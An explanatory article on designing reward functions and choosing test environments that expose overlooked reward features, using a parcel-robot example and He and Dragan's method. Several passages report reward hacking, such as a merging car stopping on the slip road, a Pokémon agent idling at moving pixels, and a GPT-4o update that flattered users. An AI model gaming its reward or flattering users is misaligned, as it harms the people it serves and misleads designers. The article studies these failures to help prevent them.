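# Generating edge-case environments that expose overlooked reward features

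## Why a reward function can pass its tests and still be wrong

A reward function is a rule that turns behaviour into a number, so that a computer can search for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, and in planning, where it computes a good course of action from a model of the world. Usually a person writes the rule, and she can check it only in the situations she thinks of or happens to meet. Assisted reward design widens that check with software that treats the written reward as possibly wrong, searches for situations in which it may lead to bad behaviour, and shows those to the designer before the machine goes into service. Dragan and He (2020) presented the idea in a workshop talk, *Assistive Robust Reward Design*. He and Dragan (2021) developed it into a working method in *Assisted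 Robust Reward Design* and tried it on a simulated car.

### The terms, and a delivery robot

In this literature, an environment is a decision problem without the reward: the possible states, the available actions, how actions change states, and a starting position. Formally, it is a Markov decision process without its reward function. A road with two parked cars is one environment, and moving one of the cars makes another.

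A feature is a measured quantity that a reward can weigh. He and Dragan's simulated car has six: deviation from a target speed, effort of steering and accelerating, distance from the centre of the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and how far the car strays past the edge of the road. A linear reward adds up each feature over a whole journey, multiplies each total by a weight, and sums the results:

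reward of a journey = weight₁ × total₁ + weight₂ × total₂ + …

The proxy reward is the one the designer has written down. The true reward is the one that would produce the behaviour she wants in every environment that matters. She does not have the true reward, and He and Dragan assume only that it belongs to the family of rewards under consideration. Regret in an environment is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour that the proxy leads to.

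Suppose a designer is programming a robot to carry parcels across courtyards, which it maps as grids. Her reward has two features, minutes travelled and flowerbed cells crossed. Each minute subtracts 1 point, which only sets the scale, since doubling both weights wouldn't change the robot's choices. If asked, she would accept a detour of up to five minutes to spare one cell of flowers, so the true penalty is 5 points per cell. But nobody has asked her, and she enters 0.1 as a placeholder. She then tests the robot in a dozen paved courtyards, where it takes the quickest route every time, as she wants it to there.

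She cannot learn anything about the placeholder from those tests. In a paved courtyard, every route crosses zero flowerbed cells, so the penalty term is zero whatever its weight. A penalty of 0.1, 5 or 500 gives the same ranking of routes and the same behaviour, and so would a weight with the wrong sign, which rewards the robot for trampling flowers. Testing in more paved courtyards would not help. Even a courtyard with flowers is no use if every route crosses the same number of flowerbed cells, because the penalty then changes every route's score by the same amount.

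The thirteenth courtyard is a garden. The quick route takes 6 minutes and crosses two flowerbed cells, while the longer route takes 10 minutes and crosses none. Under the proxy, the quick route scores −6.2 and the longer route −10, so the robot drives through the flowers. Under the true reward, the scores are −16 and −10, so the regret is 6 points, compared with zero in all twelve earlier courtyards. This makes the garden an edge-case environment for this proxy, but a fairly coarse test. The robot switches from the quick route to the longer one when the penalty rises above 2 points per cell, so its choice shows only whether the penalty is above or below 2.

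The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's preference order. By that definition, the robot's reward is correct in the paved courtyards but misspecified in the garden. Calling a reward "right" therefore means little unless we specify the environments.

### Four ways for the reward to be wrong

The flowerbed count, with its placeholder weight of 0.1, is an example of an ignored feature. It is on the list and the robot measures it correctly, but its weight is so close to zero that the count never changes a decision.

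After the bad result in the garden, the designer might raise the penalty per flower cell to 20, which overweights flowers. In a courtyard, the quick route takes 10 minutes and crosses one flower cell, while the way round takes 25 minutes. The proxy gives these routes −30 and −25, so the robot goes round. The true reward gives them −15 and −25, so the designer would have preferred the quick route, and the regret is 10 points. Overweighting flowers is equivalent to underweighting time, because only the ratio of the two weights affects which route the robot chooses.

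A spurious feature is harder to notice, because its weight may look sensible. Suppose the designer built the flowerbed counter from photographs in which the beds were always green and the paths never were, so it actually counts green cells. At a new site, the robot makes a long detour around a path painted green and drives over a bed of bare soil with bulbs in it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a blend of what people find acceptable and something that happened to earn reward in the training data but has no intrinsic tie to acceptability once the system is in use.

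The designer may also care about something that the reward does not measure. Residents sleep on the ground floor, and she would not want the robot rattling past their windows at five in the morning. The reward counts only minutes and flowerbed cells, so no choice of the two weights can express this absent feature. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that omitting an attribute amounts to being indifferent to it; a driving reward that counts progress but omits passenger experience can produce violent acceleration.

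The remedy depends on the kind of error. When a feature is ignored or overweighted, some other set of weights would produce the right behavior, and a method that compares weights may find it. When a feature is absent, the designer needs to add a new measurement. A spurious feature, such as the green count, can be fixed by shifting its weight to a genuine flowerbed count if the feature list includes one. Otherwise, the designer again needs a new measurement.

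Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify reward errors differently, as wrong relative weights, a different quantity standing in for the same concept, or the right quantity measured over too small an area. They trained agents on nine wrong proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, penalising lane changes too lightly did harm, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not. The robot example would lead us to expect this difference, because a wrong weight does no harm unless it changes a choice.

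In one of their experiments, a motorway-merging task, the reward used average velocity in place of average commute time. Small policy networks learned to merge the controlled car, slightly slowing the others. Larger networks learned to stop it on the slip road, which raised the average velocity but left its passengers stuck. The reward and the road were the same in both cases, so a reward can also pass its tests because the optimiser is too weak to find the bad behaviour. He and Dragan avoid this problem by assuming that the planning works, and searching over environments does not by itself solve it.

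### Cases outside the courtyard

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Whidden's first-hand account of training an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for every screen that looked different from the screens already stored. This worked well in the starting room, and the agent soon found its way out. Outdoors, it stopped beside some animated water and flowers with characters walking about, because the moving pixels kept producing new screens. Indoors, new-looking screens had coincided with new places, so the flaw didn't show until the agent reached moving scenery. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new.

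Commercial systems fail in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. This account is based on OpenAI's own investigation and does not establish how much each change contributed.

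OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced some models' habit of mentioning goblins or gremlins to a spurious feature of a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures above answers to the same problem that didn't. The company found the cause only after several model releases.

The driving literature suggests that these errors don't come from carelessness. Knox and colleagues applied nine published reward functions for self-driving cars to two hypothetical trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real-world standards hardly apply. The reward functions were published even though this comparison takes only arithmetic and no training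 run.

### The ordinary design cycle

A reward function can pass its tests and still be wrong partly because of how people write rewards. He and Dragan describe the usual process as a cycle. The designer picks some environments that seem representative, writes a reward that produces good behaviour in all of them, and keeps testing until she finds an environment where the behaviour is bad. She adds that environment to her set, revises the reward so that it works on the whole set, and resumes testing. Dragan and He's slides show a driving reward going through versions 1.0 to 4.0 this way. At every stage, the machine optimises the current version as though it were final.

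Most designers write reward functions by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. Although this task is far simpler than driving, about 53% wrote a reward whose optimal behaviour departed significantly from what they intended. Eight groups that had designed driving rewards described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had started from a linear reward and adjusted it until the learned behaviour satisfied them.

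The cycle removes faults, but only those that its environments expose. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and they suspect that designers had already removed them through trial and error. But tuning a reward until the tests look right fits it to those tests and leaves its effects elsewhere unknown. The designer of the delivery robot would have kept adjusting the minutes term for as long as she tested only in paved courtyards. Which fault she finds next depends largely on luck, and she may well find it after deployment.

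Automation has made the cycle faster but has not removed this weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes reward code, a simulator trains a policy on it, and feedback on the result guides the next revision. These methods mostly search over rewards and take the test task as given. On humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters (two of the authors) judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A faster search over rewards will presumably reach such behaviour sooner if nobody tests for it.

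### Looking for the failure first

He and Dragan keep the cycle but have the software choose the next environment. While the system is still in development, the software picks an environment that is likely to prompt a revision and shows it to the designer, rather than waiting for a failure to turn up.

1. The designer writes a proxy reward that gives good behaviour in the environments she has in front of her.
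2. The software treats that reward as evidence about the true one (an idea it takes from earlier work on inverse reward design). It keeps a set of candidate rewards that could explain what she wrote, each with a probability.
3. It samples possible environments from a simulator or a large collection, works out how the candidates would behave in each, and selects the environment where the designer's answer should narrow the set most.
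4. The designer watches what the current reward does there and revises it. The software updates the probabilities, and the next round begins.

Applied to the delivery robot, the method would treat penalties of 0.1, 5 and 500 points per flower cell as plausible, because the paved courtyards provide no evidence about flowers. It would rank another paved courtyard at the bottom, because the robot would take the same route through it under every candidate penalty. It would rank the garden higher, because a penalty of 0.1 sends the robot through the flower bed and a penalty of 5 sends it around. The designer would see the planned route across the flowers on a screen and correct the weight before deploying the robot.

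The software searches for environments that would reveal the most about the true reward, not for failures, although He and Dragan found in their driving experiments that the current reward often fails in those environments. The garden would therefore have been worth showing to the designer even if she had happened to type 5 at the start. She would simply have confirmed the route.

The method needs a simulator or a learned model of the world, and a pool of environments broad enough to include the edge cases. He and Dragan say that it works best when the pool covers everything the machine will meet in use. If the simulator can generate only paved courtyards, no ranking of them will include a flowerbed. The designer also has to recognise bad behaviour. Even so, such methods are needed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) looked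 for a comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards and found only Knox and colleagues' checks, which it considered impractical to carry out by hand in such a complex domain. It proposed automatically generating critical scenarios as a first step.

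## Treating a written reward as evidence

A planner that takes the delivery robot's reward literally will drive through a garden because of a placeholder value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made in the environments she was considering when she wrote it. From that observation, it infers a probability for each reward she might have intended.

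"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a written reward to understanding ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Inverse reward design likewise interprets a reward by considering the other rewards the designer could have written and what each would have made the robot do.

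### From a written reward to a belief

The method assumes that the better a proxy's behaviour scores under the true reward in the training environment, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. The training environment is the one she used while writing. The assumption doesn't cover how the proxy performs in other environments.

To turn this into a number, take one candidate for the true reward, with weights w, and one proxy.

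1. Plan in the training environment with the proxy, and record the feature totals of the resulting behaviour.
2. Score those totals with the candidate's weights w. Call the result score(proxy, w).
3. Multiply the score by a constant β and exponentiate.
4. Divide by the sum of the same quantity over every proxy that the designer could have written.

The result is the likelihood, the probability that a designer whose true weights are w would write this proxy:

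P(proxy | w) = exp(β × score(proxy, w)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = sum of exp(β × score(p, w)) over all possible proxies p

Bayes' rule then gives the belief. Each candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its likelihood:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × score(proxy, w)) / Z(w)

The proxy's own weights enter these formulas only through the behaviour they produce. Two proxies that lead to the same behaviour in the training environment therefore yield the same belief. (In the original version the designer expects a slightly noisy robot, so the feature totals are averages over its possible journeys. The robot below always takes the best route.)

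Suppose that the flowerbed weight is equally likely to be 0, −0.5, −2 or −5, that each minute subtracts 1 point, and that the designer could have typed a penalty of 0.1, 1, 5 or 20. In a paved courtyard where the quickest route takes 8 minutes, all four proxies send the robot along that route. It scores −8 under every candidate weight, so the likelihood of the penalty the designer typed is exp(−8β) divided by four times exp(−8β), or one quarter, whichever weight is true. Because the likelihood is the same for every weight, each weight's probability stays at 25%, even after a dozen paved courtyards.

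Now suppose she works in the garden instead, where the 6-minute route crosses two flowerbed cells and the 10-minute route goes around them. She tries several penalties and settles on 5, which makes the robot take the 10-minute route. The table gives the belief in each case.

| Flowerbed weight | At the start | After paved courtyards | After the garden, β = 0.1 | After the garden, β = 1 | After the garden, β = 10 |
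|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 25% | 22% | 3% | under 1% |
| −2 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| −5 | 25% | 25% | 33% | 64% | 67% |

Even with the largest β, −5 is not the only plausible weight. At a weight of −2, the two routes are equally good, so a designer with that weight might well have chosen the longer one.

### How good a designer is she?

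The constant β sets how reliably the designer is assumed to pick proxies that work. At zero, she writes rewards at random, so her choice carries no information. When β is large, she almost never writes a reward that behaves worse than another she could have written. The effect of a given β depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

A high β is dangerous when she makes a mistake. Suppose she tests in the garden, overlooks the flowers on the screen and leaves the penalty at 0.1. With β at 1, the probability of the true weight, −5, drops from 25% to 0.1%. With β at 0.1, it drops only to 17%, and later evidence can easily raise it again.

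*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where assuming too high a β hurt the inferred reward more than assuming too low a β. It also proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones for any β. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side or, better, measuring β by asking people to give feedback according to a known reward. In their experiments, four such rewards with five answers each were enough for a good estimate.

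Those experiments used demonstrations, comparisons and commands to stop, not written proxy rewards. The formula for proxy rewards has the same form, so the advice probably carries over, but a good β for them would have to be measured separately. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that a low β makes learning inefficient, while a high β can lead to overfitting.

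### Planning for rewards nobody wrote

Most of the information in the garden comes from the normalising constant, Z(w). The longer route crosses no flowers, so it scores −10 under all four candidates, and the numerator of the likelihood is the same for each. The candidates differ only in how they score the route she didn't take. Avoiding the flowers wastes four minutes if the weight is 0 but saves six points if it is −5. Without the normalising constant, the garden would be as uninformative as the paving. The constant also prevents a candidate from gaining an advantage by adding the same amount to every journey's score.

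The sum takes a lot of computation because a planner has to solve the environment for each alternative proxy to find out what the robot would have done. Four possible penalties require solving four planning problems, but a car reward with six features and ten possible settings for each requires solving a million. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, each of which needs its own plan.

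The behaviour a proxy produces does not depend on which candidate reward is true, so Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy, store the trajectories and score them under every candidate. In some experiments, they planned for 100 proxies and used the results to update a belief over a million candidate rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each and adds up the plans' exponentiated scores. They found that including the candidate itself in the sample helped, as though the designer could have written exactly what she wanted. This is presumably because a candidate's own best behaviour contributes the largest term to its sum, and a random sample can easily miss it. For their simulated car, He and Dragan also use samples.

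The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible journeys through the training environment:

Z(w) = (sum of exp(reward of a journey under w) over all journeys)^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from watching someone perform a task. The planner computes what the robot would do under the proxy, and the method then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. If β is 3, her reward for the paved courtyard counts as three demonstrations of the quickest way across. A better designer has a higher β, so her proxy counts as more demonstrations. The substitution is reasonable because the method treats a proxy only as evidence about good behaviour in the training environment. However, it changes the comparison, because the sum now includes journeys that no proxy would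 produce.

### Acting on the belief

A robot with a belief over rewards can still be careless if it maximises expected reward, because with linear rewards this is the same as using the average weights. After the paved courtyards, the average flowerbed weight is −1.875. In the garden, the quick route then scores −9.75 and the longer one −10, so the robot still drives through the flowers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They sample weights from the belief, find each trajectory's lowest score under those weights, and choose the trajectory whose lowest score is highest. In the garden, the quick route's lowest score is −16, under a weight of −5. The longer route scores −10 under every weight, so the robot takes the longer route.

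This kind of planning depends on where the programmer sets zero. If she measures every route relative to the quick one, the quick route scores 0 under all four candidates, and the longer one scores −4, −3, 0 and 6. The longer route's lowest score is then −4, so the cautious robot takes the quick route through the flowers. Changing the zero point would not affect a planner that maximised expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the starting state, the feature totals from the training environment, and a term that compares each trajectory with all the others available. The training totals worked best in their tests. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

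They also found it safer to take the worst weights separately at each time step than once for the whole trajectory, because a small sample may not contain a single set of weights that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

### Lavaland

The experiments take place in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward is for reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, but the designer forgot that lava might exist. The experiments compare a robot that follows the proxy literally with robots that use inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measure how often each enters a lava cell.

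In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. No lava appears in training, so every lava weight produces the same behaviour during training and remains plausible, as with the flowerbed. The literal robot may cross the lava if the shortest route runs through it, while the cautious robot steers around it.

A second version tests spurious features. The robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, and their readings always match in training. A proxy that uses only one sensor is therefore not evidence that this sensor is the better one. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as a target. A literal robot whose proxy uses the second sensor heads for the lava. The cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors identify.

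Both versions give the robot labels for the relevant features. In the harder experiments, it receives only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. None of them is an indicator for lava. The simulated designer values a target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one variant, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains turns those values into weights on the raw numbers. In the other, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward applies to the labels.

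Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in the simple versions, with similar results on raw observations. Lava has unusual readings, and rewards that penalise those readings fit the designer's choice as well as the reward she wrote does. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it has no label for lava and sometimes labels a lava cell as a target. The inference also has to work with behaviour planned on cells the classifier has already sorted, which makes it harder to discover how uncertain the reward is.

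The paper shows the rates only as bars on a chart, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size. The measure is also narrow, since a robot that never moved would enter no lava. No person wrote a reward for these experiments; in the simple versions, the program picked the proxy at random. The experiments are good evidence that the inference leaves the right things uncertain, but they provide little evidence about whether it interprets human designers correctly.

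### The price of caution

Worst-case planning avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, so it also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The delivery robot might come to a courtyard with a covered walkway, a surface that none of its tests included. If the plausible weights for the walkway run from −3 to 3 per cell, the planner scores every cell at −3. The robot will make long detours around the walkway even if the designer built it for the robot to use. It also learns nothing about the designer's wishes by staying away.

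One alternative is to let the robot act but keep its options open. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) adapts an existing penalty for actions with irreversible effects. For each action, the method calculates how much less of each candidate reward the robot could later collect than if it had done nothing, then averages these losses, weighting each by the candidate's probability. The penalty applies only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot can begin a plan and pause just before a step that would rule out something the designer might value. The delivery robot could drive up to the flowerbed and wait there for more information.

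The more recent *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, without trying to identify which is correct. This protects against more kinds of error than relying on a single proxy. But a policy that has to do well across the whole set presumably gives up some of the same unexpected good outcomes.

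Asking the designer would settle the question about the walkway, whatever the answer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential. A practical objection to a robot that asks about everything first is that, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. This objection is weaker for He and Dragan's method, which asks its questions during development, before any user is waiting for the robot to finish a task.

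The questions must also cover the right environments. Mindermann and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant whose owner adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight but forgets to include this, and the assistant later buys her an overnight ticket. A human assistant who knew only that she dislikes stopovers could not have guessed that she also dislikes night flights. Mindermann and colleagues' method has her choose from small sets of rewards, which can reveal her preferences among flights she would not have picked first. But all the questions refer to one training environment, and the weight of any feature missing from it stays unknown. They suggested designing new environments to fix this, which He and Dragan's method does.

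### Real designers and the assumed one

Asking more questions makes the assumptions about the designer more important, because every answer is interpreted using the same likelihood. The central assumption has some support from a study by Booth and colleagues, in which 25 of the 30 experts' rewards were valid when the food and water lay in adjacent corners of the grid, but only 14 when they lay in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as a reason to treat rewards as observations.

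Booth and colleagues' study also suggests that designers' mistakes follow patterns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model implies that errors are independent. But 83% of Booth's experts scored states by how good each one seemed, although a learning program maximises total reward over time, and designers who share this habit will err in the same direction. For example, one expert gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under the resulting reward was to stay at the water and drink for ever.

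Repeated errors of this kind can produce high confidence in the wrong reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which extends the method to several environments, treats the rewards written for them as independent given the true reward. When β is 1 and the robot's designer overlooks the flowers in one garden, the odds favor a weight of 0 over the true weight of −5 by about 400 to 1. If she overlooks them in a second, identical garden, the odds rise to about 160,000 to 1, because the calculation counts the repeated mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

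The normalising constant adds an assumption about what she could have written. Suppose the robot's settings page only accepts penalties between 0 and 1. In the garden, every penalty in that range sends the robot through the flowers, so her choice carries no information and the belief should stay at 25% for each weight. If the software assumes that she could also have typed 5 or 20, it will infer that she doesn't mind losing the flowers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error with simulated demonstrations. In one case the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The inference assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and produced a badly wrong belief. In their randomised tests the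 median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, but a few cases had very large losses. At worst, the inference moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in problems with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in a model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the average squared error in the reward weights is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour. Roughly, the condition is that once raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. These results, too, concern demonstrations.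 They suggest that a better designer model will usually help, although the patterned errors in Booth's study are not small.

It is safer to assume that a proxy reward is linear than that the true reward is. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* finds that most reward functions written by language models are weighted sums, and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. But what people want may depend on combinations of features. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms. Inference that wrongly assumed a linear reward produced confident estimates but still led to high regret in new environments. Once they allowed quadratic candidates, questions about linear proxies were enough to learn the reward well. The proxies can therefore stay simple as long as the set of candidate rewards is rich enough.

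Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that a robot that stays in its training environment needs only a reward that produces the right behaviour there, but if the robot moves to a new environment, this set has to include the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing Lavaland's terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. No weighted sum of those values is likely to come close to the true reward, but Bayes' rule would still assign the candidates probabilities that add up to 100%. It would do the same for the delivery robot, whose flowerbed weights cannot represent the residents asleep on the ground floor.

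## Scoring environments by how far candidate rewards disagree

Bayes' rule turns the designer's written rewards into a belief over candidate rewards. To choose which environment she should look at next, He and Dragan use an acquisition score, which estimates how much her answer in each environment would narrow the set of candidates. Only a distinguishing environment, where at least two candidates lead to different behaviour, can score above zero.

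### One round of the search

He and Dragan's program chooses an environment in five steps. The numbers come from their driving experiments.

1. It represents the belief by 500 sets of weights, sampled so that more probable weights turn up more often.
2. It draws 64 candidate environments from the development pool, giving every environment the same chance.
3. It plans a journey for each set of weights in each environment and records the journey's feature totals.
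4. It uses those totals to compute the information gain of each environment.
5. It shows the designer the environment with the largest gain.

The designer then writes a reward for the new environment. The program scores each of the 500 sets of weights by how likely her answer would be if that set were correct, draws 500 sets from them in proportion to those scores, and repeats the process. With this technique, called a particle filter, the program doesn't have to store a probability for every possible combination of six weights.

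Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty:

gain(M) = H(belief now) − average of H(belief after the designer answers in M)

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here M is the environment, the p's are the probabilities of the candidates, and H is the entropy of the belief in bits. The entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely candidates, 1 bit for two, and 0 for a single certain candidate. The program computes the average before the designer sees the environment, by treating each candidate in turn as the true reward and predicting how she would answer.

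He and Dragan want the robot to earn a high true reward after deployment. They cannot maximise this reward directly because the program has no access to the deployment environments during development. They instead try to identify the true reward, because a robot with exactly the right reward would have no regret in any environment.

Two simplifications keep the calculation manageable. The program plans only one round ahead, although He and Dragan note that planning several rounds together could do better. It also assumes that the designer's next answer will equal the true weights, so it simulates one answer per candidate instead of averaging over every reward, good or bad, that a designer with given wishes might write. He and Dragan report that this shortcut works well in practice. The simulated answer still affects the score only through the behaviour it produces, so a paved courtyard scores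 zero.

### Three courtyards scored by hand

Suppose the four flowerbed weights from before, 0, −0.5, −2 and −5, each have a probability of 25%, so the belief starts with an entropy of 2 bits. Each minute subtracts 1 point. Assume for now that the designer's answer is noiseless, meaning she always chooses the route that is best under her true weight.

In the first courtyard, the short route takes 4 minutes and crosses two flowerbed cells, while the detour takes 6 minutes and crosses none. The short route scores −4, −5, −8 and −14 under the weights 0, −0.5, −2 and −5, and the detour scores −6 under all of them. The short route is therefore better under the first two weights and worse under the last two. Whichever route the designer wants, two equally likely candidates remain, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit.

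If the detour takes 12 minutes instead, only the weight of −5 favours it. There is a 25% chance that the designer wants the detour, which would leave one candidate and no uncertainty, and a 75% chance that she wants the short route, which would leave three candidates and an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

In a courtyard with two routes and no flowerbeds, the quicker route scores higher under every candidate reward. The program can predict the designer's answer with certainty, so the gain is 0.

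The program would therefore show her the courtyard with the 6-minute detour. A noiseless choice between two routes yields at most 1 bit, and only when the candidates' probability is split evenly between the routes they predict. So the best environment changes as the candidates' probabilities change. If the weight of −5 had a probability of 50% and the other three shared the rest equally, the 12-minute detour would give 1 bit and the 6-minute detour only 0.92.

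### Disagreement with little at stake

If the flowerbed cells and the extra minutes in the first courtyard are divided by 100, the short route still takes 4 minutes but crosses only 0.02 of a flowerbed cell, and the detour takes 1.2 seconds longer. The candidates split exactly as before, so the gain is still 1 bit, but the worst possible mistake now loses 0.08 points instead of 8.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a score that takes the stakes into account. In their setting, a human expert demonstrates the task in each chosen environment instead of writing a reward, but the program faces the same choice of what to show next. For each environment and each policy (a rule for choosing actions), they define the Bayesian regret:

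expected regret(M, policy) = average over candidates of (best possible score in M − policy's score in M)

They then solve a two-part problem, the maximin:

chosen environment = the M that maximises [the minimum over policies of expected regret(M, policy)]

The inner part finds the policy that hedges best between the candidate rewards, and the outer part finds the environment where even that policy is likely to lose the most.

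In the courtyard with the 6-minute detour, taking the detour loses 2 points if the weight is 0, 1 point if it is −0.5, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.75. The short route loses 2 or 8 points under the other two weights, for an average of 2.5, so the smallest expected regret is 0.75. With the 12-minute detour, the short route has the lower expected regret. It loses 2 points under the weight of −5 and nothing under the rest, for an average of 0.5. The paved courtyard has no regret, so these three courtyards rank in the same order as they did under information gain. The shrunken courtyard, which ranked at the top under information gain, has an expected regret of only 0.0075.

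The shrunken courtyard may deserve a higher rank. The designer's answer there would show whether her penalty is above or below 1 point per cell, just as it would in the original courtyard, and the program could apply that answer wherever flowers matter more. But a person may not notice a robot clipping 2% of a cell, or may not care enough to answer carefully.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give two arguments for scoring environments by regret. First, some earlier methods pick whatever situation leaves the program most uncertain, so they may waste the expert's time on states that no sensible policy would visit. Those states don't affect regret. This argument has less force against He and Dragan's version of information gain, which already counts only differences in behaviour. Second, regret steers the search away from impossible environments. A program that simply looked for courtyards where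 the robot scores badly would soon wall off the exit, but every policy does equally badly in a sealed courtyard, so the regret there is zero.

The regret score also comes with a guarantee, Lemma 4.1. If the maximin regret over a set of environments is zero, then the average of the candidate rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in that set. The proof is short:

1. A policy's total score is linear in the reward. The policy with the lowest expected regret is therefore the one that is optimal for the average reward.
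2. If the maximin regret is zero, this policy has an expected regret of zero in every environment.
3. Regret is never negative, so an average of zero means zero regret under every candidate that has positive probability.
4. The true reward is one of those candidates, so the policy is optimal under the true reward.

The last step fails if no candidate matches the true reward, so the lemma does not apply in that case. When it does apply, the search can stop before the belief has settled on one candidate. For example, if the weights −2 and −5 favoured the same routes in every courtyard in the pool, there would be no need to determine which weight is right.

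### Finding the worst environment

Kleine Buening and colleagues give two search methods. One applies when the program can set the possible moves in each state independently. In the courtyard, this would mean that any cell could hold a bench or not, regardless of the other cells. The program keeps estimates of each cell's value under every sampled reward and under the average reward. In each sweep, it gives every cell the option that most widens the gap between the average of the candidates' best values and the best value under the average reward. It repeats this until the estimates settle, then returns the layout. One of their experiments has 50 states with 15 options each, so each sweep compares only 750 options even though they combine into more than 10⁵⁸ environments.

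The other method needs only a collection of simulators. In each simulator, the program trains one policy on its current best guess at the reward and a separate policy on each candidate reward. For each candidate, it measures how much lower the first policy scores under that reward than the policy trained on it. It then adds up these shortfalls and picks the simulator with the largest total.

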